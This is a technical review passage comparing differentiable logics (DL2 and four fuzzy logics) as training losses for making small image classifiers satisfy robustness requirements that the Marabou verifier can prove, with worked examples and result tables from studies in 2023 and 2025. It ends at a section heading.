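# Which differentiable logic gives more verified neural networks? DL2, Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager compared

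## The five logics, the training loop and the verifier

A differentiable logic translates a logical formula into a number that gradient descent can improve. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter a numerical penalty called the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss normally measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the training data. With a differentiable logic, a developer can add a penalty for breaking a stated requirement, for example that a slight change to a picture must not change the label the network gives it.

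Several such logics exist, each with different arithmetic. Fischer and colleagues designed DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) for this purpose in 2019. Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logic are fuzzy logics, in which truth runs from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Logicians had studied them long before van Krieken and colleagues analysed them as loss functions in 2022. Since 2023, researchers have trained the same networks under different logics and counted how often the requirement then held, and the later studies used a formal verifier for some of the counts. In 2026, the verifier comparison expanded to include two more logics, STL and QLL.

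### Why accuracy is not enough

Training on data penalises mistakes only at the data points, while a requirement usually concerns other points. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that a network cannot learn robustness, the best-studied requirement, from data alone, because its definition covers inputs outside the data set. For example, if each pixel in a 28 by 28 grey picture has a brightness from 0 to 1 and can shift by up to 0.2, the possible pictures fill a cube in 784 dimensions. The training set typically contains only the picture at the centre, so the ordinary loss leaves the rest of the cube unconstrained.

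A network trained on data alone can be accurate and still fail verification on almost every input. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, trained small networks on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs. When the networks learnt from data alone, a verifier could confirm robustness for between 0 and 1.5 per cent of the images. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their data-only networks labelled 97.6 per cent of test digits correctly, yet for every digit it examined, the verifier found a picture within a radius of 0.2 that broke the requirement.

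An attack, meaning a search for such a picture, can show that a requirement fails but not that it holds, because a violation may exist at a point the search never tried.

A verifier such as Marabou, which most of the studies here use, checks the whole region at once. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes constraint-based verification, which encodes the property as a set of constraints and solves them to decide whether it holds. The constraints represent the network's arithmetic, the bounds of the region and the negation of the requirement. Any solution is an input in the region that breaks the requirement, so if there is no solution, the requirement is proved for the whole region.

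Verification is difficult because of the network's ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Each unit splits the problem into two linear cases, so k units whose input sign is unknown can produce up to 2^k combinations. Marabou combines logical solving and integer programming with methods that bound the units' values, and good bounds can rule out cases before the solver has to examine them. *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024, revised 2025) describes Marabou as sound and complete, meaning that its proofs and counterexamples are correct and that with unlimited time it would always find one or the other. But the problem is NP-hard, so verification can take a very long time. Both the 2025 comparison and the 2026 study therefore verified very small networks, with two convolutional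 layers of 4 and 8 channels, and stopped Marabou after 30 seconds per image. Each proof covers only the region around the image being verified.

### The training objective

All these studies train towards the same kind of target. Write f for the network, θ for its weights, x for a training input and y for its correct label. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of

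prediction loss(f(x), y) + λ · max over x′ in B(x; ε) of constraint loss(x, x′, y)

Here B(x; ε) is the cube of all inputs x′ that differ from x by at most the perturbation radius ε in each coordinate. The prediction loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The constraint loss is the translated formula's value under DL2, and 1 minus its truth value under a fuzzy logic. The objective takes the constraint loss at the worst point in the cube to represent a "for all" statement, because if that point satisfies the formula, every point does.

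A DL2 loss has no upper limit, while a fuzzy loss stops at 1, so a fixed weight λ could make a difference of scale look like a difference between logics. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) weights the prediction loss by λ and the constraint loss by 1 − λ. For the 2025 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues used GradNorm, which adjusts the loss weights during training so that the tasks progress at similar rates, because their earlier grid search had left some logics badly tuned. In the 2026 study, they set λ from the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, which keeps the constraint's effect on the network's weights at half that of the data.

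Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at every training step, so an attack approximates it. The simplest is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which Casadio and colleagues write as

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every coordinate by the full radius, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps of this kind and, whenever a step leaves the cube, moves the point back to the nearest place inside it. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack climbs the loss. PGD often fails when its step size is badly chosen. AutoPGD, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, adapts the step size as the search progresses, which leaves the number of iterations as the main setting. In the 2025 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues ran AutoPGD with 20 to 40 iterations and 3 to 70 random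 restarts during training, then doubled the iterations for testing.

Any point that PGD finds has a loss no higher than the true maximum. Training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a low final value doesn't prove that the network satisfies the property. The logic's formula guides both the search for a bad point and the correction of the weights, so a poorly shaped formula can do damage at either stage.

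### "And" and "or" in five versions

DL2 starts from comparisons and translates "x ≤ y" as max(x − y, 0), the amount by which x exceeds y. This value is 0 when the comparison is satisfied and grows with the size of the violation.

Unlike DL2, the fuzzy logics give truer statements higher values, up to 1 for full truth. Each takes its "and" from a t-norm, a function of two truth values whose result doesn't depend on their order or grouping, never falls when an input rises, and equals y when the inputs are 1 and y. The matching "x or y" is 1 minus the "and" of 1 − x and 1 − y. In the table, the slope is the rate at which the value of "x and y" changes with x. For Yager logic, S stands for (1 − x)^p + (1 − y)^p, where p is a parameter of at least 1.

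| Logic | "x and y" | "x or y" | Slope of "and" in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | x + y | x · y | 1 |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 1 if x < y, 0 if x > y |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | 1 if x + y > 1, otherwise 0 |
| Product | x · y | x + y − x · y | y |
| Yager | max(0, 1 − S^(1/p)) | min(1, (x^p + y^p)^(1/p)) | (1 − x)^(p−1) · S^(1/p − 1) if S < 1, otherwise 0 |

Yager logic is a family of logics with a parameter p. At p = 1 it is the same as Łukasiewicz logic, and as p grows it approaches Gödel logic. The list of derivatives in the 2025 comparison prints Yager's condition with the inequality reversed. The formula for "and" shows the error, because its value is constant at 0 once S exceeds 1.

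A more serious discrepancy concerns DL2. The overview of logics in the 2025 framework paper gives x · y for "and" and x + y for "or", the opposite of the table above. Three other papers give the sum for "and": the 2025 comparison, the 2026 study, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), which restates DL2's original definition before encoding a version of it in a proof assistant. A simple calculation also supports the sum. Suppose one part of a conjunction holds, with violation 0, and the other fails by 0.4. The sum is 0.4, which correctly indicates a failure. The product is 0, which in DL2 means the whole formula is satisfied, as it should be for "or" but not for "and". The framework paper's entries are almost certainly transposed in print. Its software extends the library built for the 2025 comparison, where "and" is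 a sum, so there is little reason to suspect the same error in the code.

Fuzzy logics have no standard way to handle a comparison between two ordinary numbers, so the 2025 comparison had to define one. It gives "x ≤ y" the truth value 1 − max(x − y, 0)/(|x| + |y|), which measures the overshoot relative to the size of the numbers. Under DL2, the false claim 21 ≤ 20 has a loss of 1 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 has a loss of 1,000, while under the fuzzy rule both have a truth value of about 0.98. All four fuzzy logics use this rule in that study, so they produce the same loss for a requirement that consists of one comparison. Their losses can differ only if the requirement has connectives.

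The logics also differ in how they handle negation and implication, and a logic's name does not always determine which implication a study used. DL2 has no negation of its own and moves it into the comparisons, so that "not (x ≤ y)" becomes "y < x". It then treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B". The 2025 comparison negates a fuzzy truth value x as 1 − x, so the same definition of "if" gives max(1 − x, y) with Gödel's "or" and 1 − x + x · y with the product "or". These are the Kleene–Dienes and Reichenbach implications, which is why product logic appears in that study under the name Reichenbach. Another construction defines "if x then y" as the largest value t for which "x and t" does not exceed y. It gives 1 whenever x ≤ y; otherwise it gives y in Gödel logic and y/x in product logic. With x = 0.9 and y = 0.6, Kleene–Dienes gives 0.6 and Reichenbach gives 0.64, while the second construction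 gives 0.6 in Gödel logic and 0.67 in product logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, both constructions give min(1, 1 − x + y), which is 0.7 here.

### One conjunction in all five logics

In this example, a requirement has two parts joined by "and". Their truth values are 0.9 and 0.6 in the first case, and 0.2 and 0.3 in the second. For simplicity, the example uses each part's shortfall from full truth as its DL2 violation, which gives 0.1 and 0.4 in the first case, and 0.8 and 0.7 in the second. On a real comparison the two scales differ, as the case of 21 ≤ 20 shows. Yager's exponent is 2 in both cases. Per unit of improvement in a part, the slopes give the rise in truth for the fuzzy logics and the fall in loss for DL2.

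| Logic | Value at 0.9 and 0.6 | Slope for the part at 0.9 | Slope for the part at 0.6 | Value at 0.2 and 0.3 | Slope for the part at 0.2 | Slope for the part at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Yager | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DL2 (a loss) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

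When the two parts of a conjunction have truth values of 0.9 and 0.6, the fuzzy logics all give the conjunction a value between 0.5 and 0.6, but the gradients differ much more. With Gödel logic, training increases only the weaker part. Łukasiewicz logic and DL2 give both parts equal gradients. Yager logic strongly favours the weaker part but still gives the stronger one a small gradient, and product logic favours the weaker part more mildly.

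At the lower values of 0.2 and 0.3, the Łukasiewicz sum 0.2 + 0.3 − 1 is negative, so the formula cuts it off at 0. Yager's formula also gives 0, because S is 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13, whose square root exceeds 1. Both formulas are flat there, so the constraint loss provides no gradient for improving a network that violates the requirement this badly, even though it has more to correct than the network in the milder case. The product still has a weak slope, and DL2's slope is as steep as before.

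Rewriting the fuzzy values as losses makes the family resemblance plain. If u and v are the shortfalls of the two parts, then 1 minus the truth of the conjunction is

- max(u, v) in Gödel logic,
- min(1, u + v) in Łukasiewicz logic,
- u + v − u · v in product logic,
- min(1, (u^p + v^p)^(1/p)) in Yager logic.

For a conjunction whose two parts have shortfalls u and v, DL2's loss is u + v. The Łukasiewicz loss is the same sum capped at 1. In training, the two logics differ in this cap and in how they score a comparison.

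The more parts a requirement has, the sooner the loss reaches its ceiling. A ten-class robustness requirement has nine parts. The Łukasiewicz loss goes flat once their shortfalls from 1 add up to 1, as they do when every part has a truth value of 0.88. The Yager loss with exponent 2 goes flat when all nine have dropped to about 0.67. The product loss never goes fully flat, but when all nine parts are at 0.5, its slope for each is only 0.5^8, or about 0.004. The Gödel loss responds to only one of the nine parts.

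Varnai and Dimarogonas named this property *shadow-lifting* in 2020. A conjunction has it if improving any one of its parts always improves its value. Raising the 0.9 in the example to 1.0 leaves the Gödel value at 0.6, so Gödel logic fails. Raising the 0.3 to 0.4 in the second case leaves the Łukasiewicz and Yager values at 0, so they fail too. With the same change, the product rises from 0.06 to 0.08 and DL2's loss falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The formal definition, used by Affeldt and colleagues and in the 2025 comparison, sets all parts to the same nonzero value and requires the partial derivative with respect to each to be positive. DL2 meets this definition once its sign is flipped so that larger means truer.

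Of the four t-norms here, only the product is shadow-lifting. The property depends on the sign of the slope, not its size. In the table, product logic meets the condition at 0.2 and 0.3 even though its slopes are a fraction of DL2's. A theorem by the same two authors also limits which other algebraic properties a shadow-lifting "and" can have.

### Three requirements called robustness

In this literature, "robustness" refers to several different formulas, each requiring some property to hold for every x′ within ε of a given input x.

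*Standard robustness* requires the distance between the outputs f(x′) and f(x) to be at most δ. The 2025 comparison measures that distance as the largest change in any single output. The requirement doesn't depend on the correct label, so a network that consistently misclassifies a picture can satisfy it.

*Strong classification robustness* requires the score of the correct class to stay at or above a threshold δ. Fischer and colleagues used it for DL2 with δ = 0.52 on the predicted probability.

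*Classification robustness* requires the correct class to keep the highest score. The usual definition uses the operation "pick the largest", which has no usable gradient. The 2026 study instead writes the property as a conjunction that requires the correct class to score at least as high as each class. With ten classes, nine of these comparisons can fail.

Only the last of the three contains "and". An experiment on either of the others can compare DL2 with fuzzy logic in general, or test how a logic scores a single comparison, but it cannot rank the four t-norms.

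Whether strong classification robustness implies classification robustness depends on what the network outputs. If the outputs are probabilities and the threshold exceeds 0.5, the implication holds, as Casadio and colleagues point out, because no other class can reach the same probability. At or below 0.5 it fails. It also fails for raw scores (logits), which the verified experiments use because Marabou does not support softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. For example, if the threshold is 3, the correct class scores 5 and another class scores 7, the strong requirement holds although the network gives the wrong answer. In the 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues call classification robustness the stronger notion, and in practice it is much harder to satisfy, but on raw scores it does not imply strong classification robustness either. If the correct class scores −1 and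 every other class scores −2, the network satisfies classification robustness but fails the strong requirement for any positive threshold.

Casadio and colleagues would rather avoid both classification versions. A formula that mentions the correct label penalises a network for inaccuracy as well as instability, so the constraint loss overlaps with the prediction loss. Standard robustness keeps the two separate, but it is harder to check because it compares two runs of the network. In the 2025 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues could not verify it with their tools. The tools seem to have been the obstacle, since Casadio and colleagues had already obtained Marabou results for standard robustness on small fully connected networks.

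### What the studies measure

*Prediction accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly, whether or not it meets the requirement. Three other measures take the requirement into account, and the later papers follow Casadio and colleagues' definitions of them.

*Random-sample satisfaction* (the papers' "constraint accuracy", CAcc) is the share of points drawn at random from the region around each input that satisfy the constraint. *Attack-based satisfaction* ("constraint security", CSec) is the share of inputs for which an attack finds no violation. *Verified satisfaction* ("constraint satisfaction", CSat) is the share of inputs for which the verifier proves the constraint on the whole region. The names are easy to confuse, and the original DL2 paper used "constraint accuracy" for the attack-based measure.

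Random sampling is by far the easiest of the three tests to pass, because in a space of hundreds of dimensions the violations tend to lie where a random draw almost never lands. A high score can therefore be misleading. In the 2026 study, the data-only MNIST networks satisfied classification robustness on 94.0 per cent of random samples at a radius of 0.2, but an attack succeeded against practically every test digit.

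Verified satisfaction can never exceed attack-based satisfaction on the same inputs. If the verifier proves the constraint for an input, every point in the region satisfies it, so no attack can find a violation and the input also counts as a success in the attack-based measure. The reverse does not follow, because a weak attack can miss a violation that exists. Using the same inputs matters in practice because the 2026 study verified only a fixed random subset of the test set, as verification is computationally demanding.

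The attack may be weaker for some logics than for others. An own-loss attack searches for violations using the loss of the logic that trained the network. Where that loss is flat, the attack has no gradient to follow, so a network can score well because the attack misses its violations. The 2026 study therefore reports a second figure, from attacking every network with the same loss, QLL's. Only this common attack applies to a network trained on data alone, since no logic was used to train it.

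Some verifier queries reach the time limit with neither a proof nor a counterexample, and how a study counts these *unknown* cases can change its result. If the verifier proves the constraint for 40 of 100 inputs, refutes it for 20 and leaves 40 undecided, the constraint holds for between 40 and 80 of them. Verified satisfaction is then 40 per cent of all inputs, or 67 per cent of the decided ones. The second figure can even exceed attack-based satisfaction, which would be 50 per cent if an attack found violations for the 20 refuted inputs and 30 of the undecided ones. The 2025 comparison divides by the decided queries, whereas the 2026 study divides by all of them and lists the unknown share in a separate column, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

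## The first comparisons, in 2023

Two groups compared the logics experimentally in 2023, and neither ran a verifier. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, June 2023) put DL2, the four fuzzy logics and STL into one formal language and included a small experiment. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (November 2023), Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan presented a larger experiment as a "research preview". They later identified two faults in its design.

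### Six logics in one language

Before 2023, each logic had its own notation and gaps. DL2 handled "for all" outside the logic, by running an attack. The fuzzy logics could not state a requirement over a continuous region. STL had no quantifiers. Varnai and Dimarogonas had designed its connectives in 2020 for Signal Temporal Logic, a language for requirements on signals that change over time. In STL, positive numbers count as true and negative numbers as false, and "and" is a smooth function weighted towards its lowest input.

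Ślusarz and colleagues defined a language in which a developer writes a requirement once, including its quantifiers, and then chooses which logic turns it into a loss. This let them check all six logics for the same properties. Only STL had all the geometric properties they listed, which help gradient descent, and only Gödel logic had all the logical ones.

One of the logical properties is soundness, which means that a formula with the value for full truth is true. Łukasiewicz and Yager logic lack it when a formula contains both negation and implication. Suppose p and q are false comparisons with truth values 0.4 and 0.7. "If not p, then q" is false, because its premise holds and its conclusion doesn't. But "not p" has the value 0.6, so the Łukasiewicz value of the whole formula is min(1, 1 − 0.6 + 0.7) = 1. The constraint loss is therefore 0, and minimizing it does not correct the network.

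Only Gödel logic always gives the same value to "every point satisfies A and B" and "every point satisfies A, and every point satisfies B", although the two statements mean the same thing. Suppose a region has two points. At one, A is violated by 0.5 and B holds; at the other, B is violated by 0.5 and A holds. Under DL2, the first statement has a loss of 0.5, the loss at the worst point, while the second has a loss of 1, because its two parts each lose 0.5 and are added together. So with every logic except Gödel's, writing the same requirement in a different way can change how a network is trained.

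### The experiment in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*

In their abstract, Ślusarz and colleagues announce an empirical study "in neural network verification". It consists of what they call preliminary tests, on a two-layer network that classified MNIST digits. The requirement was standard robustness. They wrote the input and output distances coordinate by coordinate, so the formula is an implication with 1,568 pixel comparisons in its premise and 20 output comparisons in its conclusion. The comparisons on each side are joined by "and". Unlike the compact form of standard robustness, this version could in principle distinguish the four t-norms.

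Ślusarz and colleagues used a total loss of α times the prediction loss plus β times the constraint loss, and varied the two weights in their tests. They plotted accuracy and constraint satisfaction against the relative weight of β. They gave no table or percentages, and their only comment on the outcome is that it broadly agrees with trends in earlier literature, so the logics can't be ranked from what they reported.

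Their definition of "for all" takes the formula's value at the point where it is lowest, but their implementation drew points at random instead of searching for that point, because they considered good search heuristics too complex for the paper. They also state that the work doesn't attempt to verify networks. Their software, an extension of a tool called Vehicle, can pass requirements to a verifier, but they did not use it that way and left a thorough evaluation of the logics to future work.

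It is unclear how the fuzzy logics scored a comparison, because the paper uses two different rules. Its table of definitions has a rule based on the hyperbolic tangent of the difference, which gives "5 ≤ 3" a truth value of about 0.04. A worked example a few pages later gives the same statement 0.75, using a rule based on the difference divided by the sum. Flinkow and colleagues adapted the second rule.

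### The research preview of November 2023

Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They left out STL and tested one connective at a time.

Flinkow and colleagues tested implication with a *class-similarity* constraint made of ten rules, one for each class. A typical rule in their workshop talk was that if the network gives "dog" a probability of at least 0.1, it must rate "cat" at least as likely as "truck". The original DL2 experiments used a stricter premise, that "dog" is the top class, which is either wholly true or wholly false. All fuzzy implications agree in those two cases, so Flinkow and colleagues softened the premise to show how the implications differ. They also joined the ten rules with the product "and" in every fuzzy run. The "Gödel" row below therefore gives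 results for Gödel's implication combined with the product "and", not for Gödel logic as a whole.

The table gives the share of pictures that satisfied the constraint, the share with the correct label, and the weight λ on the constraint loss. Goguen's implication, from product logic, is y/x, and Yager's is y to the power x. The sigmoidal version bends Reichenbach's implication into an S-shape. The squared version applies Reichenbach's implication to x² and y², then takes the square root.

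| Implication | Constraint satisfied, Fashion-MNIST (%) | Constraint satisfied, CIFAR-10 (%) | Label correct, Fashion-MNIST (%) | Label correct, CIFAR-10 (%) | λ, Fashion-MNIST | λ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.31 | 48.65 | 77.55 | 79.06 | – | – |
| DL2 | 89.15 | 52.21 | 77.88 | 78.55 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gödel | 91.30 | 81.56 | 63.46 | 77.65 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 80.59 | 72.94 | 75.39 | 78.82 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
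| Łukasiewicz | 97.28 | 87.75 | 64.64 | 76.06 | 4 | 6 |
| Goguen | 95.54 | 88.67 | 67.25 | 74.83 | 3 | 10 |
| Reichenbach | 92.56 | 80.51 | 76.79 | 79.14 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 93.63 | 80.87 | 77.06 | 78.30 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reichenbach, squared | 95.94 | 90.74 | 76.88 | 78.31 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Yager | 80.15 | 73.19 | 74.14 | 77.81 | 1 | 0.8 |

The conjunction experiments used a *group* constraint on the traffic signs, with four groups: speed limits, prohibitions, mandatory actions and warnings. The network had to give each group a total probability close to 0 or close to 1. For example, if it gives three speed limits probabilities of 0.12, 0.31 and 0.11 for a picture, it breaks the rule because the group's total of 0.54 is not close to either. Every fuzzy run used the product "or", so only the "and" differed.

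| Conjunction | λ | Constraint satisfied, GTSRB (%) | Label correct, GTSRB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 49.97 | 89.93 |
| DL2 | 7 | 77.25 | 88.16 |
| Gödel | 5 | 74.20 | 88.38 |
| Łukasiewicz | 5 | 78.43 | 85.26 |
| Product | 5 | 77.56 | 86.52 |
| Yager | 5 | 76.47 | 87.47 |

Flinkow and colleagues concluded that fuzzy logics were better for implication and that DL2 was slightly ahead for conjunction. DL2's lead depends on counting label accuracy as well as constraint satisfaction. On constraint satisfaction alone, Łukasiewicz comes first on the traffic signs, and only about four points separate the best logic from the worst. They report each figure without a spread over repeated runs, so a gap of that size may be due to chance.

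The figures from Flinkow and colleagues don't quite support their claim that every logic clearly improved constraint satisfaction and only slightly reduced accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the Kleene–Dienes and Yager networks satisfied the constraint less often than the baseline, and Gödel's implication lowered accuracy by 14 points. In the talk, the group reported only the general finding that a constraint loss helps, and left open which translation is best.

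### Constraints only at the training pictures

The preview applied the constraint loss only to training pictures and randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured versions of them. When Flinkow and colleagues extended the study, they attributed the constraints' small effect to this restriction, because a dataset may not contain enough examples that break the constraint. Under DL2, a picture that satisfies the constraint has a loss and slope of 0, so the network learns nothing from it.

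In the original DL2 experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained without any constraint loss already satisfied the stricter class-similarity rules 93.67 per cent of the time, which left DL2 only a few percentage points to gain. To make the task harder, Flinkow and colleagues trained on 10 per cent of Fashion-MNIST, half of CIFAR-10 and 90 per cent of the traffic signs, and gave a tenth of the pictures wrong labels.

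This seems to have worked better than their later criticism suggests. The baselines broke the constraint on about half of the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images, which gave the networks plenty of violations to learn from. Violations were scarcer on Fashion-MNIST, where the baseline already satisfied the rules 84 per cent of the time.

The more serious gap for verification is that training did not search the region around each picture for violations. Random crops and colour changes cannot replace a search for the worst violation in that region. The 2025 comparison added such a search.

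### The loss weight

A year earlier, in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) had warned that the constraint loss from a logic such as STL, whose values cover the whole real line, will unbalance training unless it is rescaled before being combined with a standard loss.

The preview's formulas show how large the effect can be. Suppose a network gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.60 for "dog", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.10 for "truck". These probabilities break the rule that "cat" must be at least as likely as "truck". Assume the other nine rules hold fully.

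- DL2 multiplies the amount by which "dog" exceeds 0.1 by the amount by which "truck" exceeds "cat". The loss is 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025.
- Reichenbach's implication has a premise with truth value 1, so its loss is the shortfall of the conclusion. The preview divides the difference by the sum of the two numbers plus 0.05, which gives 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

If training moves a little probability from "dog" to "cat", the prediction loss rises by 1/0.60, or about 1.67, per unit moved, because the correct label has become less likely. The DL2 loss falls by 0.55 per unit and the Reichenbach loss by 6.25. If both logics have a weight of 1, the Reichenbach loss falls by more than the prediction loss rises, so the network starts to repair the violation. The DL2 loss falls by too little, so the network moves probability the other way. DL2 would also start to repair the violation at any weight above about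 3, but a comparison at a weight of 1 would make it look as if only Reichenbach's implication enforces the rule.

Flinkow and colleagues knew about the problem and chose a weight for each logic separately. They trained networks with each logic at 15 weights from 0 to 10 and kept the weight that gave the best combination of label accuracy and constraint satisfaction. With nine translations on two datasets and five on the third, this took 345 training runs of 200 epochs (passes through the training data) each.

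Even so, the search may have left DL2 at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-10 it gave DL2 a weight of 0.4 and Reichenbach a weight of 0.8. At those weights, the pull towards "cat" in the example is 0.22 under DL2 and 5.0 under Reichenbach. The data's pull in the opposite direction is 1.67. DL2 satisfied the constraint on only 52 per cent of pictures, and Reichenbach on 81 per cent. One invented picture can't prove that the weights caused this gap, but Flinkow and colleagues thought a poor weight was the most likely reason for DL2's weak result against the fuzzy implications.

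The published weights give other reasons for doubt. The options included a weight of 0, which is equivalent to the baseline, so a search that keeps the best combined score should never end up below the baseline, apart from random variation between runs. On Fashion-MNIST, five of the nine translations scored below the baseline if the combined score is the product of the two percentages, and three did if it is the sum. On CIFAR-10, the search gave Goguen's implication the largest available weight, 10, so its best value may be higher. Two other CIFAR-10 weights, 1.2 and 1.6, aren't on the stated list, which suggests that the search was finer for some logics than for others. One of these weights was used for the squared Reichenbach implication, which had the highest constraint satisfaction on that dataset.

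A finer grid might still not have shown which logic was best. Flinkow and colleagues found that the results rose and fell irregularly as the weight increased, and that short trial runs did not predict long ones. They warned that a bad choice of weight could make an operator that should do badly outperform one that should do well. In the first version of the extended study, from July 2024, they called the preview's comparison unfair for this reason and replaced the grid search with GradNorm.

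### What follows for verified satisfaction

Ślusarz and colleagues sampled points at random, while Flinkow and colleagues checked only the pictures themselves. Neither study used an attack or measured verified satisfaction. Flinkow and colleagues call their measure "constraint accuracy" in the preview. Later papers use that name for random-sample satisfaction, but the preview's measure involves no sampling of the region around each picture.

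The preview's figures set an upper limit on verified satisfaction. Each picture lies inside the region a verifier would check, so a network that breaks the constraint at the picture would also fail the check of that region. On the same pictures, verified satisfaction of the group constraint could not have exceeded 78.43 per cent for the Łukasiewicz network or 74.20 per cent for the Gödel network. These limits do not show which network would have scored higher. Both could have scored close to 0, or the Gödel network could have come out well ahead.

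These requirements would also have been hard to verify as written. The group constraint sums probabilities, and the class-similarity rules compare a probability with 0.1, so both depend on softmax, which rules out Marabou. To use a verifier, Flinkow and colleagues had to change the requirement as well as the training.

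## The 2025 comparison on four image datasets

In the extended study, published in *Science of Computer Programming* in 2025, Flinkow and colleagues trained convolutional networks for 50 epochs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs. During training, they searched the region around each image for violations and used the worst one found to compute the constraint loss. They also ran Marabou on three small MNIST networks.

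Each attack-based figure below comes from a single epoch. Flinkow and colleagues chose the epoch in the last tenth of each run with the highest product of prediction accuracy and attack-based satisfaction, both measured on the test set. They don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs, so small gaps between logics may be due to chance.

### The attack and the loss weights

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that its loss levels off after a few iterations, so running it for longer hardly strengthens the attack. A network can therefore look more robust than it is. AutoPGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the region, and checks its progress at set points, the first three being after iterations 5, 9 and 12 in a 20-iteration run.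 It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not changed at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. When both used the standard prediction loss, AutoPGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks trained to resist attacks.

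GradNorm, which replaced the 2023 grid search, sets the loss weights. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, designed it for networks that learn several tasks at once. Here there are two tasks, predicting the label and satisfying the constraint, and each has a weight that changes during training. GradNorm updates the weights in four steps:

1. It measures the size of each weighted loss's gradient, usually only at the last layer the tasks share, and takes the average, G.
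2. It divides each loss by its value at the start of training, which shows how much of the task remains. It then divides this by the average over the tasks to get a ratio r, which is above 1 for a task that is lagging.
3. It shifts each weight so that the task's gradient moves towards the size G · r^α.
4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks, here 2.

Suppose the prediction loss has fallen to 0.2 of its starting value and the constraint loss to 0.6, and their gradients have sizes 3 and 1. The average gradient size is 2. Dividing each loss's remaining fraction by the average fraction, 0.4, gives ratios of 0.5 and 1.5. With α = 1, the target gradient sizes are 1 for prediction and 3 for the constraint, so the constraint gains weight. With α = 0, both targets are 2, however far each loss has fallen.

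If one logic's loss were ten times another's everywhere, GradNorm would cancel the difference, which a fixed weight cannot do, although someone still has to choose α. Chen and colleagues found that GradNorm matched or beat exhaustive searches over fixed weights, but they tested it on tasks such as estimating depth in photographs of rooms, not on logical constraints.

GradNorm can also fail when one task is too easy. In the first version of the extended study (July 2024), the constraint's weight on MNIST fell below zero, and constraint satisfaction then dropped sharply. A negative weight rewards the network for breaking the constraint. Flinkow and colleagues advised stopping training before that point.

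### Standard robustness

The standard robustness constraint allows each output probability to change by at most 0.1 when the picture changes within a given radius, which was 0.4 on MNIST and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset | Training | Label correct (%) | Random-sample satisfaction (%) | Attack-based satisfaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Baseline | 99.17 | 79.41 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | DL2 | 92.97 | 99.44 | 80.82 |
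| MNIST | Fuzzy logic | 91.02 | 100.00 | 93.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Baseline | 89.79 | 55.81 | 0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 79.22 | 99.66 | 58.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fuzzy logic | 75.23 | 99.55 | 86.89 |

The table has only one fuzzy row per dataset because standard robustness is a single "at most" comparison, and all four fuzzy logics use the same rule for it. The experiment therefore compares DL2's rule for "at most" with this shared fuzzy rule.

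Those two rules make training focus on different pictures. Let d be the largest change in any output. When d exceeds 0.1, the DL2 loss is d − 0.1, which has a slope of 1. The fuzzy loss is (d − 0.1)/(d + 0.1), which has a slope of 0.2/(d + 0.1)². That slope is 5 just above the limit, 1 at d = 0.35 and 0.17 at d = 1. GradNorm can scale the whole loss but cannot change its shape, so fuzzy training gives the most weight to pictures that only just fail. This may be why more of them pass with fuzzy training.

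The gain came with a drop in prediction accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, of almost 15 points with fuzzy logic and almost 11 with DL2. Accuracy matters especially for this constraint, because a network that gave the same output for every image would satisfy it perfectly.

### Traffic-sign groups and the reversal since 2024

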